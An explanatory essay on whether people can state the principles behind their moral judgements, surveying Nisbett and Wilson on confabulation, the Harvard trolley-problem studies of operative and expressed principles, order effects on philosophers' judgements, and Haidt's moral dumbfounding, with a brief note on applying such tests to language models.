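# Introspective access to moral principles and tests of moral competence

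## What is the difference between making a moral judgement and justifying it?

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is permissible, forbidden, required, better or worse. A justification is the reason a person gives for that verdict. Most people assume that the reason they give is the reason they judged as they did. Psychologists who study morality have often assumed this too, and the best-known tests of moral reasoning score the reasons people give or prefer. But experiments since the 1970s suggest that people can be confident but wrong about the sources of their own judgements. Psychologists disagree about how often this happens with moral judgements, and about what a test that scores reasons measures when it does. These questions now also apply to artificial intelligence systems, because researchers have recently begun giving them the same tests.

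### Two trolley cases

The standard illustration is a pair of imaginary railway accidents, based on the "trolley problems" that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented both to visitors to a public website. In one, Denise is a passenger on an out-of-control train. She can let it hit five people on the track ahead, or turn it onto a side track where it will hit one. In the other, Frank is on a footbridge as an out-of-control train approaches. He can let it pass and hit five people, or shove the heavy man next to him in front of it, which will stop it in time.

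If Denise acts, five people live and one dies, and the same goes for Frank. Yet 89% of respondents said that Denise may turn the train, and 11% said that Frank may push the man. (These figures come from 2,646 people and use only the first case that each of them saw, so an answer to one case could not colour the answer to the other. Most of the 2,646 were Americans, and all had come to the website of their own accord.)

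The gap between the verdicts on Denise and Frank is very large, and it is hard to say what justifies it. If five lives outweigh one, Denise may turn the train and Frank may push, but if it is wrong to kill an innocent person, neither may act. Someone who counts lives to explain the verdict on Denise and cites the ban on killing to explain the verdict on Frank still has not said what about the footbridge case makes the ban apply.

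People could cite real differences between the two cases to justify judging them differently. Frank needs the man's body to stop the train, whereas Denise foresees the death on the side track but does not need it. Under the principle of double effect, harm that one merely foresees may be permissible where the same harm, used as a means, would not be. Frank also puts the man in a new danger, while Denise redirects an existing one, and Frank makes physical contact with his victim. Hauser and colleagues point out that any of these differences, alone or in combination, could explain the split in judgements, and that the two cases cannot show which of them does because they differ in all these ways at once.

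When a person judges the cases differently, her *operative principle* is a factor that reliably changes her judgements when it alone varies, whether or not she can name it. Her *expressed principle* is the one she cites when she justifies a judgement. If varying only physical contact changes her judgements, then contact is operative for her, even if she has only ever talked about the value of life. Her operative and expressed principles may also be the same.

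*Introspective access* is the ability to report what actually produced one's judgement without guessing from outside evidence. A correct guess does not count, because a friend could make the same guess by knowing what usually influences people. *Confabulation* is a sincere but false account of why one judged or acted as one did. It differs from lying, since the speaker believes it, and from admitting that one does not know.

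### Why a sincere reason can be wrong

The classic argument for distrusting such accounts comes from experiments that mostly have nothing to do with morality. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For instance, memorising "ocean–moon" was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when an experimenter asked him to name a detergent. All eight such cues on the list raised the frequency of the intended answers, on average from 10% to 20%.

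Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer. The students almost never mentioned a word pair as a reason, even though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

A doubling implies that about half of the students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and any one of them may have been right about his mother. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that their cues may have been only one of several causes, and that a participant who named another cause may have named a more important one. The students' answers to a direct question were more telling. When asked whether the word pairs had had an effect, about a third said that they probably had. But when Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who claimed an influence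 by their estimate of the number whom the cue had in fact influenced, the ratio ran from 0 for some words to 244% for others. This means that for some words no student noticed the cue's influence, while for others far more students claimed to have been influenced than can have been.

People still answer "why" questions fluently. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people pick out a plausible cause, using theories about what leads to what. Many of these theories come from their culture, and people apply them to themselves much as they would to anyone else. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may just have asked herself why people enjoy parties, rather than observed the cause of her own enjoyment.

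The best support for this comes from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated her likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. A separate group saw only a short description of each fact and guessed how it would influence them.

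The readers' reports about themselves closely matched the outsiders' guesses, with correlations between .77 and .99 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). Both groups were right about the intelligence ratings, where the readers' reports correlated .94 with the actual effects and the outsiders' guesses .98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects (−.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders' guesses were no more or less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could guess from a general description.

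That standard is demanding, but as the argument stands, I think it is a sensible way to decide whether someone has *shown* access.

The comparison with observers is weaker as evidence that subjects lack access to their cognitive processes, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a critique of Nisbett and Wilson, objects that this comparison confounds any test of their thesis. It also calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that their data do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to answer as they think they should. Other critics have disputed the statistics of the applicant study, and a reanalysis of its data claimed to find signs of access.

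Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepting most of the findings and offering a model of when reports go wrong. What a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, and she can report it best during the task or just after. If an experimenter asks about something she never attended to, she has nothing to retrieve, so she infers an answer. On this account, many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review were bound to produce inferences. Experimenters often asked too late, and sometimes they asked about things participants could not have remembered. For example, a participant in one group cannot remember why he behaved differently from the people in another group, because he never made that comparison.

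People's reports of their own thinking can be very accurate when experimenters ask at the right time about the right thing. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated their rule on each trial, and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They also reinterpret an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson used as evidence. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had solved the problem. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint, and that those who didn't mention it had thought of the solution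 all at once.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. How far we can trust a person's explanation of her moral judgement therefore depends largely on whether she attended to the factor that influenced it. If she deliberately counted the lives on each track, her report that she did so deserves some trust. If she reached her verdict on Frank without conscious reasoning, her explanation is probably an inference, which may be good or bad. And if she considered Frank and Denise separately, she has no comparison to remember when asked why she judged them differently.

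### The comparison with grammar

The political philosopher John Rawls had already given a reason to expect something like this in morality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared the sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. According to a review of John Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mikhail showed that Rawls modelled this part of his theory on Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

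Hauser (2006), in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, gives examples from grammar of judgements that people can make but often can't explain. Every speaker of English knows that "Romeo loves Juliet" is fine and "Him loves her" is not, but few can say why. Speakers also shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but nobody shortens "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". No one taught them this rule, and even young children do not break it. Linguists work it out by collecting verdicts on sentences and looking for a principle that fits them, since asking speakers to state the rule would not work. Rawls thought that moral philosophy was probably in a similar position, and that a correct account of people's moral capacities would need principles well beyond the maxims they cite in everyday life.

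Hauser builds a much bolder theory on this, with an inborn moral faculty whose universal principles each culture adjusts. One can doubt that whole theory and still accept the more modest point that people can follow a rule they are unable to state. Hauser also notes some limits to the comparison with language. Most people have no ready intuition about new questions such as stem cell research, and reason their way to a view. And someone who learns what principle has been guiding her moral judgements may start to apply it on purpose (or, presumably, to resist it), whereas knowing the deep principles of syntax doesn't change how linguists talk. Moral competence also differs from grammatical competence because a whole community can accept a moral verdict and be wrong, whereas a sentence that all native speakers accept is grammatical.

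The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas and assigned them to stages by the reasons they gave. According to Hauser, researchers in Kohlberg's tradition assumed that the principles people articulate are the ones behind their moral conduct. Hauser likens this to asking a child why one can say "Frank is there" but not "Where Frank's", and expecting the child's answer to contain the rule. Cushman and Greene likewise write in *The Philosopher in the Theater* that psychologists long assumed that ordinary people judge by explicit principles, and they cite Kohlberg for this. These descriptions come from critics who had a rival theory. Even so, Hauser grants that the tradition produced rich and reliable data on how children's justifications change as they grow up, though it is a mistake to read those data as a record of how the children judge.

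### What "moral competence" can mean

In linguistics, competence is a speaker's unconscious grasp of the principles of her language, and performance is what she actually says, for example when she is tired or arguing. Hauser applies this distinction to morality. He uses "moral competence" to mean the system that produces moral judgements. On the strong version of his theory, a person whose emotional circuits stopped working would still judge normally but would behave badly. Other researchers use the term quite differently, and conflating its meanings causes a lot of confusion.

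Moral competence can mean judging well, or reaching sound verdicts about particular cases, which a person can do without being able to explain any of them. It can mean reasoning well, which involves finding the considerations that bear on a question, weighing them and putting them into words. A skilled advocate can do this while defending a terrible verdict. It can also mean acting well, which people often fail to do. Nisbett and Wilson describe a series of experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people heard, for example, what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room. The more people overheard it, the less likely any one of them was to help. Latané and Darley asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and participants kept denying that the presence of others had influenced them. Presumably most of them would have judged that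 one ought to help, and could have given excellent reasons.

Hauser and colleagues confined their trolley study to judgement for this reason. They asked people what they saw as right or wrong, and left open what the same people would do on a real footbridge. Likewise, a test that scores people's reasons primarily measures reasoning, and linking the score to their verdicts or conduct requires separate evidence.

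The same distinctions apply to language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, including moral ones. Alignment training is further training that developers use to steer a model towards the kinds of answer they want, such as helpful and harmless ones. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The website's visitors gave their reasons after their verdicts, whereas a model with a chain of thought gives its reasons first, though that order alone does not show that the reasons produced the verdict.

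## Can people state the principles that their judgements follow?

The verdicts on Denise and Frank do not show what people object to in the footbridge case, because the two cases differ in several ways at once. To check a person's explanation against her judgements, an experimenter needs cases that differ in only one respect, so that he can establish what changes her verdicts before he asks her to explain them. Hauser, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and others at Harvard ran two studies of this kind in the mid-2000s. They found that most people who judge it worse to cause harm than to let it happen can state that principle, but most who judge it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect cannot.

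### How a controlled pair works

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles with 18 controlled pairs, each made up of two scenarios that are alike except for one factor. According to the *action principle*, causing harm by acting is worse than failing to prevent the same harm. According to the *contact principle*, harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them. According to the *intention principle*, which is the core of double effect, harm intended as a means is worse than harm only foreseen as a side effect.

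Four of the scenarios show how the pairs work. In each, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and one man may end up in its path.

- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar. The man's body slows it, which saves the five.
- Jeff could pull a lever that would stop the man from dropping off the footbridge, but he leaves it alone. Again the man's body slows the boxcar.
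- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, which saves the five. The same lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him.

Evan's case belongs to three pairs. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, because both use the man's body to slow the boxcar but only Evan acts. Comparing him with Frank tests the contact principle, because both act but only Frank touches the man. Comparing him with Dennis tests the intention principle, because only Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man.

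Participants first rate the scenarios one at a time, mixed in with many others, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). If they tend to rate Evan's act lower than Jeff's omission, the action principle is operative in the group. After a participant has rated every scenario, the experimenters show her two of them side by side, remind her which one she rated as more permissible, and ask her to justify the difference. They ask only about pairs that she rated in the direction the principle predicts, since otherwise there is nothing for the principle to explain.

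When participants explain why they judged two cases differently, researchers can check the explanation against both verdicts, which they can't do with an explanation of a single verdict. Suppose a participant says that Evan may not pull the lever because killing is wrong. This is hard to fault as a reason for that one verdict. But if she also said that Dennis may pull his lever, it can't be her whole reason, because Dennis kills a man too.

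### Which principles people could name

The participants were 332 visitors to the Harvard group's website, mostly from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy. Each rated 30 test scenarios and two control scenarios, and the experimenters dropped anyone who accepted five needless deaths in a control or who spent less than four seconds on any scenario.

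Average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction in 17 of the 18 pairs. In the remaining pair, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. In the boxcar cases, people rated Evan's act 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points lower than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's push 1.07 points lower than Evan's act.

The participants then wrote 591 justifications. The experimenters set aside 65 as nonsensical or based on a misunderstanding and coded the other 526. They counted a justification as sufficient if it identified a factual difference between the two scenarios that could account for the person's ratings, even if this was not the difference the experimenters had in mind. One justification could receive several codes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

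| Share of justifications in Cushman and colleagues | Action pairs | Contact pairs | Intention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: gives a difference that fits the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Failed: gives a principle that does not fit them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Uncertain: does not know how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denial: now sees no moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Alternative explanation: adds facts or claims a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

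Nearly all of the sufficient justifications (95%) relied on the principle that the pair was meant to test, rather than on another difference within the pair.

In the contact pairs, most people could name physical contact as the difference, but they denied that it mattered far more often than they denied that action did. One participant felt "fooled" because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and now found that view hard to justify. Cushman and colleagues doubt that people would reason consciously from a principle about touching and then disown it when asked to explain. They think it more likely that contact influenced the ratings without any reasoning. By comparing the two texts, participants could infer that contact had affected their ratings and still see no reason why it should.

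If that is right, many of these people correctly named the principle behind their judgements without having introspective access to it. They would have inferred it from the two texts, as a stranger could have. Cushman and colleagues speculate that people don't make the same inference for the intention pairs because the difference between a means and a side effect is less noticeable than that between a push and a lever.

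The alternative explanations are harder to interpret, because some of them may be true. For example, a participant who says that she clicked the wrong button may have done so. Cushman and colleagues argue that such slips should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests. But alternative explanations followed 9% of judgements of intention and contact pairs, and only 5% of those of action pairs. They conclude that some were confabulations, made up because the person couldn't justify her ratings. They are right to claim this only of some, because if every alternative explanation in the action pairs was an honest report, honest reports could still account for more than half of those in the other pairs.

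### A harder test of double effect

In the larger study, Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged Denise's act permissible but not Frank's to justify the contrast. They used an even more generous standard, accepting any factual difference between the cases, so a participant could have passed by pointing out that Denise is a woman. Still, only 30% of the usable answers were sufficient. Some people cited a gut feeling. Others said that a death was "inevitable" in one case and not in the other, without explaining how. Others defended Denise's act by the number of lives saved and condemned Frank's because killing is wrong, without reconciling the two reasons.

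Hauser and colleagues also wrote a controlled pair of cases to isolate double effect. Ned can throw a switch that will temporarily turn a train away from five men and onto a side track. A heavy man is standing there, and hitting him will slow the train enough for the five to escape. Oscar can throw the same kind of switch, but on his side track the man is standing in front of a heavy object, and the object, not the man, will slow the train. Neither Ned nor Oscar touches anyone, and the number of people at risk is the same in both cases. Among people who saw one of these cases first, 72% said that Oscar may throw the switch and 56% said that Ned may.

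Only 5.8% of people who saw both the Ned and Oscar scenarios in one session judged them differently, presumably because the texts look similar. So Hauser and colleagues wrote to people who had seen only one scenario and showed them the other, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. Coders discarded 45 of these 68 people's justifications and found three of the remaining 23 sufficient, which is compatible with a true rate of sufficient justifications anywhere between 2% and 34%.

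Exposure to moral philosophy seems to help people explain their judgements. For Denise and Frank, 41% of people who had been exposed to it gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of those who had not. The two groups' verdicts were almost identical, with 91% of the exposed group permitting Denise's act and 11% permitting Frank's, compared with 89% and 11% of the others. People who are good at explaining themselves may also be drawn to philosophy.

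People with exposure to moral philosophy permitted Oscar's act 25 percentage points more often than Ned's, compared with 13 points for everyone else. Hauser and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups in how often they judged the cases differently, but they tested this only on people who had judged both cases in one session, and very few of those people judged them differently. Some of the philosophically educated may therefore have learned the principle of double effect and applied it on purpose.

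### How much the failures show

Harvard later found Hauser responsible for scientific misconduct. The dean's letter, printed in Harvard Magazine's *FAS Dean Smith Confirms Scientific Misconduct by Marc Hauser*, lists three published papers that needed correction or retraction. All three concern monkeys or other primates, and neither of the studies discussed here is among them. The letter also mentions five other studies without naming them, which either led to no publication or had their problems corrected before publication. The reasons for caution about the two studies discussed here are methodological.

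Hauser and colleagues excluded many answers, which makes their success rates uncertain. Of the 597 people asked to justify their verdicts on Denise and Frank, 267 left the answer blank or added an assumption, for instance that a man's body can't stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. About 99 of the remaining 330 (30%) gave a sufficient justification. If none of the 267 could have explained their verdicts, the success rate would fall to 17%, and if all of them had good reasons, it would rise to 61%. For Ned and Oscar, the same calculation gives a range of 4% to 71%.

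Both extremes are unlikely, but where the truth lies between them matters. Someone who doubts that a man can stop a train has an excellent reason to condemn Frank's push, and she may well have had that doubt as she read. If so, she judged a different scenario from the one the experimenters wrote. Hauser and colleagues reply that people invent such assumptions because they cannot account for their judgements, and cite the smaller study as evidence. As explained above, that study supports this claim for some of the cases at most. It also kept such answers in its totals instead of discarding them, so its 32% for the intention pairs is not quite comparable with the larger study's 30%.

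The researchers also did much of the coding themselves. In the larger study, two of the authors agreed on 86% of a trial batch of 29 answers, and one of them then coded all 597 alone. In the smaller study, the coders were Cushman and a colleague who knew the research, with Young breaking ties. The two coders agreed on 89% of their decisions about whether a justification had "failed". Because most justifications had not failed, they would have agreed on about 84% even if each had applied the label at random, at the same rate as they actually used it. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved, was only .32 for this label, and Cushman and colleagues advise caution about it. Kappa for "sufficient" was .77, which is excellent by the usual standards. The main finding depends on the "sufficient" label, so it is much more secure than any claim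 about failed justifications.

A deeper problem is that group averages reveal little about any one person. Five of the six intention pairs shifted the average rating by half a point or less on the seven-point scale. In one of them, a scenario about chemicals, the average shift was 0.24 points with a standard deviation of 1.51. A standard deviation that large around so small an average is possible only if some people's ratings shifted in the opposite direction. Intention clearly influenced ratings in the group. But an operative principle has to change an individual's judgements reliably, and Cushman and colleagues published averages for each pair, not how consistently each person followed each principle. A participant whose two ratings differed by chance has no principle to report, so she is right if she says she doesn't know why they differed.

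The size of the shift in ratings probably doesn't fully explain why people did so badly on the intention pairs. When Cushman and colleagues repeated their analysis with a correction for the size of the shift in each pair, the differences between the principles remained. The contact pairs also shifted ratings by almost the same amount as the intention pairs, a little under half a point on average, yet people gave sufficient justifications for them nearly twice as often.

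Chance is a more serious concern in the Ned and Oscar cases. Hauser and colleagues wrote only to people who had forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's, because only they could still give the predicted pair of answers. Someone who forbade Ned's act in the autumn and had simply become more permissive by spring would permit Oscar's, so the design could not distinguish that person from someone who follows the principle of double effect.

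It is also very hard to vary only intention. If the man's death doesn't save the five, something else has to, which is why Dennis diverts the boxcar and Evan does not. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has run similar experiments with Cushman. In the discussion under his blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), he recalls trying to isolate double effect from everything else that might influence people, such as gruesomeness or the timing of the deaths, and finding it "nigh upon impossible". He adds that matching the cases more closely also makes the effect smaller.

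These problems mostly concern people who could not name a principle. Successful explanations are also hard to interpret, because people can work out a principle after the event. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The 81% who could explain the action pairs may have reasoned from the action principle, or they may have compared the two texts and noticed that Evan pulls a lever and Jeff does not. Following Nisbett and Wilson's standard, researchers could show the same pairs to people who had not rated them, tell them which scenario someone else had judged more harshly, and ask them to guess why. If they named the action principle just as often, the participants' own success would be no evidence of access. Neither study had such a group.

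Hauser and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that people know the intention principle and would recognise it on a list. They answer that people might choose it from a list only to rationalise a verdict. That is a fair point, but it makes their position hard to refute, because they count failing to state the principle as evidence against access but would not count recognising it as evidence for access. The questions in these studies were also easier than they may look, since participants had only to say which difference they had responded to, not why acting is worse than failing to act. Cushman and colleagues note that asking why might produce moral dumbfounding, in which people hold to a judgement while admitting that they have no reason for it.

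### Where an unstated principle could come from

If people follow the intention principle without being able to state it, they must have acquired it without deliberately adopting it. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who co-wrote the larger study, thinks they have a moral grammar. On his account, a person who reads about Evan unconsciously represents Evan's action as an *act tree*. The trunk runs from the agent's movement, through the means he uses, to his goal, and side effects branch off from it. Evan's trunk consists of pulling the lever, dropping the man, slowing the boxcar with his body and saving the five. Dennis's trunk consists of pulling the lever, diverting the boxcar and saving the five, while the man's fall and death are on a branch. A rule that forbids serious harm on the trunk, but allows it on a branch if the good outweighs it, therefore forbids Evan's action and allows Dennis's.

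This theory predicts people's inability to state such a rule, because the rule refers to positions in a structure that they never consciously see, as rules of syntax do. Mikhail's supporters can also point to how widely people share the pattern. Hauser and colleagues divided people by age, sex, religion and education, and found it in every subgroup large enough to test (36 for Denise and Frank, 16 for Ned and Oscar). But all of these people had read the cases in English on an American university's website, and they may share the pattern because they had similar upbringings. Cushman and colleagues doubt that one grammar-like mechanism produces all these judgements, because people's access to the three principles differs so much. They prefer a model with several systems.

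Shaun Nichols and colleagues argue that people can learn a moral rule from examples by ordinary statistical reasoning, without inborn moral rules and even if no one states the rule's limits. Suppose a child is trying to work out whether adults forbid only causing harm or also letting it happen. Suppose too that the narrow rule covers ten kinds of behaviour, and the broad rule covers those ten and ten more. If the child's examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each is certain to be a case of causing harm under the narrow rule, but has only a one in two chance of being one under the broad rule. After five examples of children who hit, grabbed or broke things, and none of a child who stood by, the evidence is 32 times more likely under the narrow rule (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). A child who started with no preference should now strongly favour the narrow rule.

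That neatly explains the action principle, which people also find easiest to state. The intention principle is harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious which everyday scoldings would teach a child that harm used as a means is worse than harm caused as a side effect.

Cushman and Greene suggest instead that some of these principles are not moral in origin. If John rolls a ball towards twelve pins and Jane lets a ball roll into them, people tend to say that John caused the pins to fall, and meant them to, more than Jane did. If a child takes the place of the pins, the same difference in perceived cause and intent will make John look worse, without any rule about actions and omissions. As evidence, Cushman and Greene describe a study of infants aged six to seven months, who watched a hand that either always reached for a certain object or always avoided it. The infants came to expect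 the hand to keep reaching, but formed no expectation that it would keep avoiding the object. Cushman and Greene also report that the difference between acting and not acting has more influence on how much punishment people recommend than on how wrong they think the behaviour was. This fits their theory, because judgements of punishment depend more on who caused what. Much of this work was unpublished when they wrote.

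In one of their studies, which bears directly on the 81%, the experimenters scanned people's brains as they judged harmful actions and omissions, looking at a region involved in deliberately applying rules. If people excuse omissions by consulting a principle, those who drew the sharpest distinction between actions and omissions should have shown the most activity in this region while judging omissions. Instead, the region was most active in people who condemned omissions nearly as much as actions. It seemed to take deliberate effort to treat the two alike, but not to treat them differently. Brain activity is an indirect sign of what someone is thinking, but the result suggests that people who can state the action principle afterwards may not have used it when they judged.

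A person's failure to state her principle means something different under each of the three theories. Mikhail holds that the principle is in her mind but that she can't reach it by introspection. Nichols holds that she has learned a rule and may be able to put it into words. On Cushman and Greene's account, there may be nothing to state except a regularity in how she sees causes and intentions, and she or a philosopher constructs a principle later to fit that regularity.

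### Philosophers and the order of cases

The order in which philosophers read moral cases influences their judgements as much as it influences other people's, even though many philosophers have taught double effect for years and should be better placed than anyone to state their principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. People who first read about pushing a man in front of a boxcar condemned it, and many then judged turning a switch nearly as harshly. People who first read about the switch tended to approve of it but still condemned the push. The order thus influenced whether people treated the two cases alike.

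At the end, when all the philosophers had read the same cases in different orders, the experimenters asked whether using a person's death as a means to save others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports in his blog post that 62% of the philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed double effect, against 46% of those who had read the push case first. The philosophers had also judged a pair of cases about moral luck, in which the same conduct turns out either harmless or harmful. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases differently, 70% endorsed double effect, and when it encouraged them to treat the cases alike, 28% did. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

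Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers here use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that rationalise verdicts with other causes. A reader of the blog, Jeremy Pierce, objected that some philosophers think one *ought* to derive principles from verdicts about cases, so a philosopher who does this is following the proper method. Schwitzgebel replied that he did not object to principles found after the verdict, which might even be true. He was troubled that the verdicts depended on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as relevant. Pierce is right that a principle can come after a verdict without being a mere excuse, but this does not defend a philosopher whose principle depends on which page she read first.

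However, the effect on principles may not be robust. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this again with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. The effect on verdicts fully replicated. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated turning the switch at 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these cases, were about as susceptible as the others. Half of the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effect.

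But the order of the cases no longer changed which principle the philosophers endorsed. Of those who read the switch case first, 59% accepted double effect, compared with 62% of those who read it second. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers who did not already know of such research answered under conditions close to the original. That is too few to tell whether the earlier result was a fluke. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call the 2012 evidence on principles tentative and note that it included some effects they had not predicted.

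The 2015 study did find another way to influence what people endorse. Half of the participants read a version in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, as in Evan's case, instead of a push. The push and the trapdoor are equivalent under double effect, because both use the man as a means. Yet among non-philosophers, 60% of those who read about the push endorsed double effect, against 50% of those who read about the trapdoor. (Among philosophers the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could easily be chance.) Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted this. Physical contact made the push seem much worse than the switch, and double effect was then a convenient way to explain the gap, although it has nothing to do with contact. Most people in the 2006 study could not state the intention principle unprompted. Participants in the 2015 study were shown the principle, and some seem to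 have accepted it as the reason for a difference that physical contact had helped to produce.

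## Does failing to give a reason show that there was none?

Participants in the Harvard trolley studies gave their reasons in writing, and nobody challenged them. Jonathan Haidt, then a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and two colleagues had already tried a harsher method, in which an interviewer rebutted the reasons people gave. Many participants ran out of reasons but kept their verdicts, which the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Haidt took this as evidence that reasoning had not produced those verdicts. His critics reply that most participants had reasons all along, and that the interviewer merely made it awkward to keep repeating them. Both sides cite experiments, and much of their dispute is about what it means to have a reason.

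### The interviews about Julie and Mark

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave about 30 Virginia undergraduates five tasks. One, a standard dilemma about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, served as a control because people usually have plenty to say about it. Two were stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. In one, adult siblings Julie and Mark have sex once while travelling in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In the other, Jennifer, who works in a pathology lab, cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. In the last two tasks, which were not about morality, participants could drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and sell their soul to the experimenter for two dollars, on a form stating that it was not a binding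 contract.

The interviewer asked for a verdict and a reason, then argued back. If a participant said Julie and Mark might have a disabled child, he pointed to the contraception. If she said they would get hurt, he reminded her that nobody did, and if she said it was disgusting, he replied that this does not make it wrong. After each task she rated how confused, irritated and confident she felt, and how much she had relied on gut feeling. The researchers recorded whether people changed their verdicts, dropped arguments, simply declared "It's just wrong" or something similar, or admitted that they had no reason.

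At first, 20% said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did, which means about four people in this sample changed their minds. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, infer a dumbfounding rate of 68% from these figures, but that counts everyone who still condemned the siblings, including anyone who still had a reason. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005) in an interview that some participants who ran out of reasons were puzzled and a little flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that they couldn't explain it.

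This study is very small for one with so much influence, and it appeared only as a report of the psychology department at Lund University. McHugh (2018), in *"It's Wrong but I Can't Explain Why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, pointed out that it had never been peer reviewed and was still the only direct evidence for dumbfounding when he began his own experiments.

### What dumbfounding would support

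Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used Julie and Mark to introduce his *social intuitionist model*. On this model, a person who hears about an act quickly intuits that it is good or bad, and her judgement follows from that intuition. She then looks for arguments to support her judgement, as a lawyer does for a client, and mostly uses them on other people. Her arguments can change someone else's judgement by giving him a new intuition, and her disapproval alone can also change it. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict against their intuition, or think about a case privately until they feel differently about it, but he considers both rare.

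If Haidt is right, much of the research on moral reasoning needs to be reinterpreted. The reasons people give in interviews would mainly show which moral theories their community finds respectable, and only occasionally how they reached their verdicts.

Dumbfounding would support only part of this model. If a participant abandons every reason she has given and her verdict doesn't change, those reasons were probably not what kept it in place. Disgust could have done so, but so could a rule she learned as a child or a worry she didn't mention. Nor is dumbfounding evidence of whether people's arguments change other people's intuitions, or how often people reason privately about more ordinary moral questions. Haidt argued for his claims about these separately, using research on automatic judgements, biased reasoning and the link between emotion and moral behaviour.

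Haidt's argument also conflates two possible causes of a judgement, *reasoning* and *reasons*. Reasoning is the process of consciously working through a question, while a reason is a consideration that a person responds to, perhaps instantly. Someone who snatches a child back from a road has a reason but has done no reasoning. Even if dumbfounding showed that people condemn Julie and Mark without reasoning, they might still do so for a reason.

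### Did participants believe the story?

If participants never believed that the act was harmless, they had an obvious reason to condemn it. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found parts of the story. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They found it much less believable that the siblings would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for them or anyone close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these four claims at 40 or below.

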